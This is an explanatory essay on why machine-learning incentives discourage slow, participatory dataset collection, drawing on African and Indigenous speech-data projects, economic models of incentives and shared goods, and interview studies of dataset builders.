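# Why machine learning institutions discourage slow, context-specific and participatory data collection

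## What context-specific and participatory data collection requires

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A speech recogniser, for instance, learns from recordings and their transcripts. *Data work* is collecting, labelling, documenting, checking and maintaining this data, while *model work* is designing, training and tuning the models and algorithms that learn from it. A *dataset curator* is a researcher or engineer who plans and assembles a dataset, and a *data worker* is someone paid a wage or fee to collect, label or rate data.

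Curators mostly get their data in one of three ways, which differ mainly in who decides what to include. *Web scraping* means copying text, images or other data automatically from websites. The curator chooses the sites and the filters, and the people who wrote the pages have no say. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built the training text for its 2019 language model GPT-2 by scraping pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. It kept only links with at least three net upvotes, which yielded 8 million documents. Jo and Gebru (2020) used this dataset as a case study in *Lessons from Archives*, pointing out that Reddit's American users leaned young, male and urban, so that group's interests shaped the training text.

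In *contracted crowdsourcing*, paid workers collect or label data through a platform or vendor that sets the task and its rules. Workers rarely choose the questions, and Jo and Gebru observed that most such projects offer a fixed list of labels that the researchers wrote. In *community-led collection*, members of the community concerned organise the work, often as volunteers, and can change the topics, labels or terms of release.

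Careful labelling by skilled people was once more common. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers came to dismiss it as "slow and expensive to acquire" and turned to the web and to crowds of non-experts.

*Context-specific data collection* gathers data for a particular place, group or use, drawing on knowledge of that setting. In *participatory data collection*, the people the data is about help decide what to gather, how, and on what terms. A dataset can be context-specific without being participatory. For example, a company could record farmers' speech with great local expertise and still give the farmers no say.

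Many projects fall somewhere in between. For *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) paid more than 2,300 speakers of seven South African languages to record some 3,000 hours of speech. They used a custom platform, identity checks and consent contracts, much as a vendor might. But small teams for each language wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in that language and could adapt the topics to local life. Whether this counts as participation depends on who had a say in which decisions. Critics use the term *participation washing* for projects that advertise participation but give participants little or no influence.

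### One speech dataset, step by step

Kidaw'ida is a Bantu language that about half a million people speak in south-eastern Kenya. It has few publications apart from a Bible and a hymn book, and its speakers' social media posts are hard to separate from posts in neighbouring languages, so web scraping would yield very little. *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that instead built a dataset from scratch for Kidaw'ida and two larger Kenyan languages. The project ran for a year on a grant from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org.

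A project like this starts with finding partners, which was easy here because the researchers had chosen their own home languages. It is harder for outsiders. Google wanted better speech recognition for Aboriginal English, which around 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia speak. In the partnership behind *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), it worked with linguists at the University of Western Australia who already had ties to Aboriginal communities, and judged this better than trying to build such ties itself. The team approached Aboriginal scholars as advisers before it had secured funding.

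The next step is to settle what the data are for, who may use them and what contributors get. These terms can change how the data are collected. In an earlier study, the Australian linguists had recorded open-ended "yarning" sessions and heard stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide, and they keep that material closed. Google would use the new recordings and the team expected to publish them, so the team replaced yarning with prompts on general topics, which an Indigenous-owned company designed. The university's researchers also negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property into the research agreement, which the parties signed in November 2023. The team's March 2025 paper, published sixteen months later, still described the recording as future work. Despite these steps, the team concedes that Indigenous people did not have full control over the goal, because Google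 had set it.

Mbogho and colleagues chose simpler terms and released the recordings under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use them without payment or credit. They called licensing a major concern for languages like these and wanted intellectual property specialists to be more involved.

Projects also need consent and ethics review. Everyone the Kidaw'ida team recorded in conversation knew beforehand and had to sign a form. For *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) gathered about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. They also needed a national research permit and approval from a review board, the committee that vets research on people. Official approval was not enough to win speakers' trust. Many disliked handing over the identity and phone numbers that the project needed to pay them, and many expected cash on the spot. The team relied on local mobilisers, often respected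 community figures, to find contributors and gain their confidence. Such mobilisers are *participation brokers*, people who link a technical team with a community.

Collectors also need training. Facilitators in the natural language processing (NLP) project behind *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) learned to use a recording app, check for background noise, keep speakers on topic, and keep them from using French. For Kidaw'ida, fluent speakers on a monthly salary filled the equivalent role and recruited contributors they knew to be proficient.

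Before recording in Kidaw'ida could start, the team needed sentences for people to read and a platform for the recordings. Contributors wrote sentences or transcribed conversations, and the project ended with 30,000 sentences in each language. The team chose Common Voice as its platform, an open site for donated speech that the Mozilla Foundation supports. Common Voice opens a new language only after someone has translated its interface, which has more than a thousand pieces of text, and the translators had to invent Kidaw'ida words for things like "database" and "download". By the time of the paper, the project had 56 hours of Kidaw'ida from 24 speakers, and recording was continuing although the project's year had ended.

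Checking the data also requires speakers, preferably different from those who contributed it. The salaried Kidaw'ida leads corrected contributors' spelling, grammar and translations. In *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026), which covers 42 language varieties in Bangladesh, a second speaker from the same community listened to the recordings on the spot, and community members later reviewed the finished dataset for errors and culturally inappropriate content.

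Documentation records how all this was done for later users. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) lists questions for each stage of a dataset's life, including whether people consented, whether they can withdraw, and whether an ethics committee reviewed the work. Curators are meant to read the questions before they collect anything and answer them by hand, so that they reconsider their plans. Maintaining a dataset is open-ended work. Mbogho and colleagues keep their text in a repository where they can add sentences, fix mistakes and publish new versions.

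### Where the time goes

Rashid gives unusually exact times for collecting and transcribing speech. After community meetings in eight regions and a one-day pilot, sixteen collectors spent 90 days in the field, with three days of recording and one of validation for each language. Ten linguists then took four months, longer than the fieldwork, to transcribe the speech in phonetic notation, and six more people checked samples of their work. The audio totals about 107 hours.

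Paying more people shortens some of this work. Wanzare and colleagues reached 3,000 hours of speech by paying roughly 4,700 speakers and employing 20 to 40 validators per language for the unscripted recordings. Transcription still lagged in places, covering all the unscripted Somali and Maasai speech but only 60% of the Dholuo. In *WAXAL* (2026), a large corpus of African languages, paid local linguists transcribed between 10% and 17% of the audio, though partial transcription may have been the plan from the start.

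More money would not speed up other steps much. Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues (2025), in *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages*, recorded people in Ghana whose speech is hard for machines to recognise. Participants with cerebral palsy needed about four hours, including breaks, to produce 30 minutes of recordings. Each also needed a personal facilitator, because participants were less able to use the app alone than the team had expected. Marivate and colleagues limited each session to 20 minutes even with typical speakers, to avoid straining their voices.

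Agreeing on spelling also takes time. The rules of written Akan, the language Salihs and colleagues recorded, are still changing, so their nine linguists had to agree on how to write English words and newly coined ones. Two people transcribed every recording independently, and their versions often differed.

Getting permission and building trust are the hardest parts to speed up. A review board or a group of elders decides at its own pace, and a larger technical team does not make them decide sooner. Pressing for a quick yes also defeats the purpose of asking, because people who cannot take time to refuse have little influence over the terms.

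### One conference cycle

Computer scientists publish much of their work at yearly conferences with fixed deadlines, and NeurIPS is one of the largest in machine learning. For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) required the full paper and the dataset in final form by 6 May. If a dataset changed afterwards in a way that invalidated the reviews, the organisers could remove it. Reviewing began on 29 May, authors could respond from 22 to 27 July, and decisions came on 24 September, 141 days after submission (NeurIPS, 2026).

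For a slow project, the year between one deadline and the next matters more than those 141 days, because everything from finding partners to documentation has to be done before the submission date. Rashid's fieldwork and transcription alone would take up about seven months of that year. The Kidaw'ida grant paid for one year, and recording continued after it ended. In the Aboriginal English project, recording began more than a year after the agreement was signed. A doctorate leaves more room because it lasts several years, though one such dataset could fill a large part of it. A team can always submit a year later rather than skip a step, but it then goes another year without the paper.

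Participatory collection is sometimes quick. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues ran a volunteer campaign in January and February 2026 for Puno Quechua, which has some 465,000 speakers in Peru, and released *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) in May. They had a head start because Puno Quechua was already on Common Voice, with 12 hours of recordings according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025).

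The fast campaign also left gaps. Of 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 finished. Volunteers had validated only 14.7% of the 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech, since few speakers can write Quechua. Huaman and colleagues got around this step, the slowest, by using machine transcripts from a large existing model, and their best system's word error rate on spontaneous speech fell from 13.6% to 3.15%. But the test contained only about 16 minutes of speech, and on recordings from radio and social media the improved system's error rate was 27.4%, worse than the large model's 23.7%.

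### The comparison with archives

Jo and Gebru chose archives as an example of a field in which slow collection is normal. They ranked ways of collecting by how much the collector intervenes, with web crawling at the "laissez-faire" end, curatorial archives at the other, and community archives, which belong to the group they represent, in between.

An interventionist archive works from the top down. Committees are responsible for a mission statement, which defines the people or subjects the archive exists to document, and a written collection policy, which specifies what to collect, what to leave out and where to look. Professional curators then appraise each candidate collection for relevance, rarity and authenticity, and go through the accepted material piece by piece, discarding items that are irrelevant or too private. They keep records of their decisions throughout. Jo and Gebru found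 nothing like these layers of review in machine learning.

Most archivists collect material full time, and those who break the professional code can lose membership in their professional association. Jo and Gebru argue that this gives archivists a reason to follow the rules and some backing when an employer wants to cut corners. Machine learning researchers have no comparable incentive, and many of them treat a dataset as a means to a better score on a task.

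They also sketched what the archival approach would add to GPT-2's training text. Curators would write a mission statement acknowledging the reliance on Reddit, then build a second collection of English from Americans who write little online. To gather interviews and oral histories, the curators would send staff or recording kits to rural and immigrant communities.

Jo and Gebru admit that full-time staff, documentation and deliberate collecting would be expensive. Machine learning datasets also tend to be much bigger than archival ones, so nobody knows how well the methods would scale. Sharing the cost among institutions might help, but library consortia have had trouble with bureaucracy and unequal power among members, and companies may refuse to share data they profit from.

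Selective collecting also gives curators the power to decide whose records count. Jo and Gebru reply that having several layers of reviewers spreads that power more widely than having a single engineer compile a dataset. That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the reviewers are still professionals, not the community being documented. Community archives come closer to letting a community document itself, though some critics say their quality drops as more people contribute.

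### The claim under test

Jo and Gebru left open how commercial and research incentives would have to change before machine learning could adopt practices from archives. Critics of the field's institutions argue that publication, hiring, funding, deadlines and, in companies, time to market reward fast data work over slow data work. They also argue that this preference makes the data worse, or a worse fit for the people and places where a model will operate. The harm may surface long after collection, as a *data cascade*, a chain of later failures that starts with an early problem in the data.

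The claims that incentives favour speed and that speed harms data need separate evidence. Incentives could favour speed but do little harm if scraped text or machine transcripts work nearly as well. Data can also fall short when collection isn't rushed. For example, the app that Wanzare and colleagues built ran poorly on older budget phones, which excluded some of the people they wanted to record.

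## Theoretical explanations of why slow data work is undersupplied

Economists and researchers who study how science works have described three mechanisms that could stop a field from rewarding people who collect data well, even when the field depends on data. They developed some of these mechanisms without machine learning in mind, and some of the assumptions fit it poorly.

### Strong rewards for the measurable task

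Economists use *principal-agent models* to study an employer (the principal) who cannot see everything a worker (the agent) does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with more than one duty. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model the worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy indicator, x, of performance. Pay follows a linear formula:

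w(x) = αᵀx + β

With two tasks, the wage is w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β, where β is the fixed wage and each α is the extra pay for one more unit of measured performance on that task. The worker's payoff is the expected pay minus the personal cost of effort and a deduction for risk, because noisy indicators make income uncertain.

Suppose the first task is model work that leads to papers and to high scores on a *benchmark*, a shared dataset and scoring method for comparing models. The second is the parts of data work that nobody measures well, such as careful labelling or keeping contributors' trust. The employer can't tie pay to work it has no indicator for, so α₂, the pay rate for the second task, is zero. If both tasks use the same limited hours, an extra hour is equally burdensome on either one. A worker will then do some of each only if the last hour on each earns the same, which requires α₁,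 the pay rate for the first task, to equal α₂. Since α₂ is zero, a worker facing any positive α₁ will spend every hour on model work, and the employer can encourage data work only by lowering α₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that when work is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Workers on a fixed wage still work because the model assumes that people like working up to a point and will split that time as the employer asks.

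This argument depends on data work and model work competing. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase both. A researcher who has checked every recording may well find a model's errors faster, so over a career each kind of work could make the other easier, but in the months before a deadline they mostly compete for the same time.

Machine learning also has no single employer who sets α₁. Universities mostly pay salaries, roughly as the theory recommends, but hiring committees, funders and reviewers add strong rewards for papers, and none of them controls the total. The model can therefore explain how those rewards affect data work, but not why the field keeps them.

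Another remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that the employer can pay the first by results without drawing the second away from careful work. In machine learning, that would mean salaried data posts, like the full-time archivists Jo and Gebru held up as an example.

Structural biology offers a partial test. Teams race to be first to publish a protein's three-dimensional shape, and the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, holds objective quality scores for each structure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated each structure's scientific potential from what researchers knew beforehand. Teams finished high-potential structures more than two months faster than low-potential ones, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between potential and poor quality was weaker in federally funded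 groups whose mission was to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. The weaker link is roughly what one would expect if the split-jobs remedy works.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several sciences, in which researchers who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Their *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) found that teams that finished second received 21% fewer citations. Quality in this field is easy to measure, but it still fell, presumably because careers depended more on being first. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at an estimated cost of billions of dollars. A rushed dataset may be harder to repair, since a community that regrets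 taking part may refuse a second visit.

### The credit arithmetic, with invented numbers

An invented example puts the trade-off in numbers. A researcher can write four quick papers a year, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, or spend the year on one dataset with a 30% chance. The quick papers yield 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 expected acceptances and the dataset yields 0.3. To compete, an accepted dataset paper must therefore bring 1.0 ÷ 0.3, or just over 3.3 times, the credit of an accepted quick paper. The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

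| Change to the example | Expected quick papers | Expected dataset papers | Credit a dataset paper needs, relative to a quick paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 times |
| Two quick papers a year, not four | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 times |
| 60% acceptance for the dataset | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 times |
| Dataset certain of acceptance | 1.0 | 1.0 | equal |
| Dataset takes two years | 2.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 times |

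A dataset that reviewers were sure to accept would still only break even, and a two-year dataset would still need twice the credit. Resubmission doesn't close the gap either. If authors could resubmit each rejected paper twice, with the same odds of acceptance and no extra work, the ratio would rise slightly, to 3.5.

Averages also leave out the risk of having nothing accepted. If decisions are independent, that risk is 32% over a year for the author of four quick papers and 70% for the dataset curator. The difference may matter more than the average to a doctoral student or someone on a short contract.

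The example leaves out the papers that a team can later write with its own data. Those papers could make up the difference, but the team would need to write nearly three extra quick papers, each with the same 25% odds, in no additional time.

### Data as a shared good

Copying a released dataset costs almost nothing, so many groups can use what one group paid for. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Each group's payoff is b(t) − cx, where x is the amount of data it collects, c is its cost per item, and t is all the data it can use, including other groups' data. When everyone shares everything, a group stops collecting as soon as the next item is worth less than c to that group alone, however much it is worth to the others.

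Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten groups could use another hour of transcribed speech. The hour is worth $30 to each group and costs $100 to collect. Together they would gain $300, but no group will spend $100 for a $30 benefit, so nobody records the hour. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) describes an extreme case. In federated learning, several parties train one shared model without handing over their raw data, and in some settings each party's best choice is to contribute no data.

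Scraped data is also a shared good, but copying one more web page is so cheap that the scraper's own benefit usually covers the cost. Undersupply gets worse as collection becomes more expensive, so it is worst for data that takes months of fieldwork and checking.

Some of the groups that benefit from shared data could easily pay for it. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (Reddi, Diamos and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 2,000 research publications from Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found that researchers at these companies used open datasets widely, while such datasets remained scarce.

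Hakim and colleagues propose that groups exchange data one for one. Each pair swaps as many items as the smaller contributor has collected, so a group that collects more also receives more. That could suit a consortium of hospitals, but it fits community datasets badly because it works only if groups withhold data from those who contribute nothing, which rules out open release. The model also treats one group's data as interchangeable with another's, but recordings of Kidaw'ida cannot replace recordings of Dholuo. The people with most to gain from a Kidaw'ida speech recogniser are speakers of the language, who have no datasets to swap and don't write papers that cite the curator.

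Maintaining datasets raises the same problem, because the creators do the work and later users benefit. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes driving datasets whose download links break and whose code stops running after students graduate and grants end.

### Low-effort laboratories and their successors

The multitask and shared-good explanations both assume that people respond to rewards. Smaldino and McElreath's explanation in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016) does not require this assumption. Laboratories differ in their habits, and those whose habits produce more papers train more of the next generation, so these habits spread even if every researcher is honest and tries hard. As evidence of the pressure to publish, Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS,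 France's national research agency, which found that new recruits had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

Their simulation has 100 laboratories, each testing hypotheses of which only one in ten is true. Effort runs from 1 to 100, and every laboratory starts at 75. A higher-effort laboratory starts fewer studies but makes fewer false discoveries. At every step of the simulation, the program:

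1. lets each laboratory start a study, with a probability that falls as its effort rises;
2. publishes every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones;
3. removes the oldest of ten laboratories picked at random;
4. picks ten more at random and copies the one with the highest accumulated payoff, occasionally changing the copy's effort slightly.

Smaldino and McElreath ran this simulation 50 times, for a million steps each, and averaged the results. When laboratories' effort could change, it fell steadily, and the share of published findings that were false rose. They then made some of the studies replications, and penalized a laboratory by 100 times the value of a paper if another laboratory failed to replicate its result. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, when half of all studies were replications.

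Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the program from its written description. They found a coding error in the original that had hidden a temporary boom in replication. Correcting the error did not change the main conclusion.

In the model's equations, a laboratory at effort 15 starts only about 22% more studies than one at effort 75, yet it publishes about two and a half times as many new findings. Most of the extra findings are false positives, which are publishable in the model. This weakens the analogy with data work, because a rushed dataset doesn't obviously turn more experiments into publishable results, as loose statistics do. If only the gain in speed carries over to data work, selection still favours haste, but more weakly.

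Smaldino and McElreath think their interpretation holds if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises output, though they did not present a full sensitivity analysis. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) attributes the effect to bottlenecks in hiring and promotion and to numerical measures of success that people can exploit. Machine learning appears to have both, judging by its critics' descriptions, but researchers would have to measure how strongly these conditions favour quick datasets.

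### The objection from famous datasets

Some datasets have made their creators famous, which seems to contradict all three explanations. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, helped start the deep learning era. KITTI, released in 2012, became a standard reference for self-driving research. If an accepted dataset paper can earn hundreds of times as much credit as a quick paper, the factor of 3.3 in the invented example looks easy to reach.

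But the average credit for a dataset can be high even when nearly all curators earn little. Suppose one accepted dataset in a hundred earns 300 times the credit of a quick paper and the other 99 each earn 0.3 times as much. The average is about 3.3 times the credit of a quick paper, enough to break even, yet 99 of the 100 curators would have done better with quick papers.

Self-driving research roughly fits this pattern. Yoo and colleagues found 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 that introduced new real-world driving datasets, with data from nearly 50 countries, but a few releases receive most of the citations. They acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of use, and they list practical reasons for neglect that have little to do with prestige, including small size, sparse annotation, incompatible formats and dead links.

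General-purpose datasets seem more likely than local ones to become famous, because a dataset becomes famous when many researchers adopt it as a benchmark. A dataset made for one place is useful to fewer researchers, however well made it is. But which datasets count as general is partly an accident of history. KITTI's creators recorded it in and around a single German city, Karlsruhe, and researchers everywhere treated it as a test of driving perception. Researchers today would be more likely to regard a dataset recorded in an Indian city as regional.

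Such data can still be valuable. Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model on two little-used datasets, one from Northern Europe in bad weather and one from India. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. These were selected examples and don't establish an error rate, but they support the idea that the neglected data contains something the famous benchmarks lack.

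The 647 papers are also evidence against the claim that slow data work is undersupplied. Researchers collected a great deal of place-specific driving data with little prospect of fame, so the shortage in this field seems to be more in using and maintaining datasets than in collecting them. This may not be true of participatory collection, since a team can film a road without asking the people on it what to record or on what terms.

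### What each mechanism predicts

If the multitask model is right, researchers will do more data work when publication counts for less, even if nobody rewards the data work itself. Partial reforms, such as rewarding a dataset's size, should lead curators to make datasets larger and spend less time on whatever remains unmeasured. The model would be less credible if people in secure, salaried data posts cut as many corners as people competing for jobs.

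If slow data work is undersupplied because data is a shared good, we would expect organisations to invest more in data they can keep to themselves than in data they release. We would also expect public datasets to deteriorate once their grants end, even while others still use them, and teams to collect more if they get a period of exclusive use. It would count against this explanation if requiring teams to release data openly did not affect how much they collected.

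Selection changes who stays in the field, so its effects should appear from one generation of researchers to the next even if no individual's habits change. Researchers could test this by tracking early-career researchers who spent years on a dataset alongside similar people who wrote quick papers. If both groups get jobs and train students at the same rate, there is no selection against slow work. Interviews can reveal what practitioners believe about rewards, but they usually miss people who have already left.

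### Can paying contributors spoil the data?

Rewards for the people who supply data may also do harm, as those for researchers and curators can. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, published at ICML as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, that pay can crowd out the interest that makes people contribute carefully.

Santy and colleagues rely mainly on older psychology research. In one experiment, preschool children who already liked drawing were promised a reward for it, and afterwards drew less in their free time than children who had expected nothing. Their drawings were also slightly worse. Santy and colleagues think that paid data platforms make the problem worse by splitting work into tiny repetitive tasks, which workers rush or hand to a chatbot. They recommend settings that people enjoy for their own sake, such as games,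 and cite Wikipedia as proof that unpaid contributors can produce good data.

This position paper contains no new experiment on data workers. Wikipedia editors choose their topics and differ from paid labellers in many ways besides pay. Santy and colleagues also cite several studies supporting the usual view that higher pay brings more effort and better work. They want contributors to be paid fairly, perhaps as recognition afterwards so that money doesn't become the motive. It would be hard to persuade people to accept later payment in projects like the Kenyan one, where many speakers expected cash on the spot. Volunteering doesn't guarantee completion either, as few of the Puno Quechua volunteers finished.

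How labellers are paid may matter more than whether they are paid. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) deals with labellers who check an AI system's suggestions. If the system is nearly always right and pay depends on observed accuracy, a labeller can earn almost full pay by accepting every suggestion. The paper proposes auditing a small fraction of specially designed tasks, which gives labellers a reason to check carefully again while they continue to be paid.

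## Interviews with people who build datasets

Since 2020, several teams have interviewed engineers, company founders and academics about how they make datasets and what obstacles they face. These interviews are one way to check whether incentives shape data work.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020 for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. All six researchers worked at Google. The interviewees were applying AI where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, lending, landslide detection and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda. Twenty-eight worked at startups, 16 at large companies and nine at universities. The pandemic ruled out visits to workplaces, so the team held video interviews of about 75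 minutes each.

The study introduced the term data cascade. In the interviews, 92% of practitioners described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a single project. The damage ranged from wasted effort to harm to the people a system was meant to help. The interviewers asked about the later effects of data problems, and most people who have built a working system would have some to report. The 92% figure therefore shows that practitioners readily recognised the pattern, but it does not measure how often AI projects fail because of their data.

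Cascades were hard to notice early. Teams had no standard measure of a dataset's quality, so they watched the model's accuracy instead, and some problems took two or three years to appear. In addition, 74% of practitioners had to collect data from scratch, usually through partners in the field, and many admitted they were unprepared for the task.

### Four kinds of cascade

Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades by root cause. One person could report several kinds.

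| Kind of cascade | What goes wrong | All 53 | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness in the physical world | Clean training data does not match messy or changing conditions in use | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little subject expertise | Engineers decide what data means without people who know the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
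| Conflicting reward systems | The people who supply data gain little from supplying it well | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | Missing details force a team to guess or to throw data away | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The most common kind of problem often had little to do with careers or credit. For instance, a system for spotting traffic violations stopped working after wind or rain moved a roadside camera slightly. A model trained only on clean microscope images could misclassify a drop of oil as cancer. Careful data collectors would still face shifting cameras, although they might plan for them.

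Poor documentation could be just as damaging. A medical robotics team in the US lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format without understanding how the team would use it. An aquaculture team with one chance to record in a Nordic sea wrote a plan beforehand and took detailed field notes. When something later looked wrong in the data, a note recording when the team took a lunch break helped them explain the problem and keep a large part of the dataset.

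### A poaching model, from records to patrols

A wildlife project in India shows how a cascade develops. The team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, so patrollers could go there first. Developers usually test such a model by checking whether it predicts records of past poaching that they held back from training. If the records miss most of the poaching, the held-back ones miss it too, so the model can get a good score despite the gap.

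When the team began using its poaching model, the patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data only after working with the patrollers. The patrollers were already short of resources, and following the predictions might have led them to concentrate on some areas and leave others open to poachers. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report that poaching rose.

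The people who could have spotted the error were available from the start, so this is a good case for asking local experts before training a model. It is weaker evidence about incentives. The study links this kind of cascade to engineers who trust technical skill too much and rush to a first working version, but it does not report whether a deadline or a funder kept this team from consulting the patrollers earlier.

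### Rewards for engineers and for their partners

Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that model work brought prestige. Papers about models earned citations, which helped people win jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were harder to track and therefore to reward, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and labelling, especially in India and the African countries in the study, where budgets were tight. Some clients expected "magic", and some practitioners responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations.

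The category "conflicting reward systems" mostly covers cases where engineers needed data from nurses, patrollers and farmers, who already had full-time responsibilities and received little or no extra pay for collecting it. In one US wildlife project, collectors often forgot to reset a GPS app, so it logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes and the data was useless for the model. Doctors in an Indian health project disliked running long tests for an AI system, and 25 to 30% of their recordings were too short to analyse. A startup founder in India recalled a health worker who had stopped collecting data carefully because the salary, 3,000 rupees a month, was the same either way.

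Paying per item did not always solve this. In a few projects, high payments led people to collect too many examples of one kind, which skewed the dataset. The payments seem to have encouraged people to collect more of whatever the project counted, which is a different problem from the one that concerns Santy and colleagues.

The regional gap in this category is large but based on few people: eight of the 14 practitioners in the African sample and two of the 16 in the US. Most US practitioners began with existing sources such as satellite images and public datasets, so they had fewer partners whose interests could clash with theirs. Their low figure probably doesn't mean that US institutions reward data work better. The overall 32.1% also doesn't measure how many people blamed publishing or hiring. Sambasivan and colleagues treated the prestige of models as a background condition behind all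 the cascades and gave no figure for it.

Interviewees also attributed poor data work to a lack of training. University courses use small, tidy datasets and rarely teach students how to design a collection, train labellers or document the result. A US academic said that computer scientists never receive such training. People without it could handle data badly even in jobs that rewarded careful work, although universities might teach these skills more if employers and conferences valued them.

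### Curators who set out to make fair datasets

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each curated at least one dataset that they considered fair. The interviews ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and included curators from universities and companies who worked on images, text or both. Curators differed on what "fair" meant. Some focused on whom the data represented, and others on treating contributors and workers well or letting other researchers use the dataset.

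The obstacles arose at five levels, each set within the next:

- **Individual:** curators and data workers bring their own assumptions to every decision.
- **Discipline:** machine learning gives little credit for datasets and has fixed ideas about what a good one looks like.
- **Organisation:** universities and companies limit money and time, and some promote fairness mainly for marketing.
- **Regulation:** privacy, labour and copyright laws differ between countries, and few curators understand them fully.
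- **Society and politics:** people disagree about what is fair, and rich institutions have more say in the matter.

One curator described data as "a second-class citizen" in machine learning research. Another said datasets received little recognition as contributions in themselves. NeurIPS had opened a track for datasets by then, but few other venues gave them priority.

Reviewers' habits could also count against context-specific data. Reviewers often take agreement between labellers as a sign of quality, and curators expected them to ask for high agreement even on subjective questions, such as whether a remark is offensive. People from different backgrounds may reasonably disagree on such questions, and a curator may want to record that disagreement. Curators also felt pressure to compare a new dataset with earlier ones, which is impossible when nobody has made anything similar. One curator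 doubted that researchers would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Such concerns led some curators to make small datasets for testing models instead.

Within organisations, curators complained mainly about money. They struggled to persuade funders to spend thousands on recordings, and one said that nobody wanted to pay to maintain a dataset year after year, as the shared-good model would predict. A curator who dealt with commercial clients found it hard to interest them in groups with few customers, because the product already worked for the other 99%. Another problem was recruitment, and one curator had trouble finding medical experts to label radiology images even at $75 or $100 an hour.

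The slowest collection that Zhao and colleagues describe took two years. The curator wanted to comply with the law, and the sources either forbade scraping or had no interface for automated downloads, so the curator saved items by hand. The curator felt that colleagues used whatever data they could get in order to publish. Under the invented credit arithmetic, people will avoid a project like this. Zhao and colleagues do not say how it affected the curator's career.

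The curator spent the two years downloading data, and nothing suggests that the people behind the data had any say in it. Legal rules can also stop a careful project. Another curator worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prevented its release.

### Deadlines, rivals and reviewers

Credit may matter less to people whose datasets are already famous. In 2022, Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 creators of well-known datasets for *The social construction of datasets* (2024). The datasets included SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and LAION-5B, a vast collection of web images with captions. Their creators had succeeded, but they still worked in very small teams and under time pressure, which they said came from conference deadlines, funders, company schedules and the fear that a rival was building a similar dataset. Hill and Stein described a comparable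 race in structural biology.

The IKEA Assembly dataset consists of videos of people putting furniture together. Its team wanted equal numbers of men and women but recruited mostly from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of the participants were women. The team was short of time and money, so it kept all its recordings and released the dataset unbalanced.

*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a second article on the same interviews, attributes an existing posture-tracking program's lower accuracy on the women in the videos to this imbalance. But the program had presumably learned from other data. The team itself suspected that those earlier datasets lacked the range of clothing the women wore, including headscarves. The imbalance in the IKEA videos could harm later models that learn from them, but it does not explain the errors of a program trained on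 other data.

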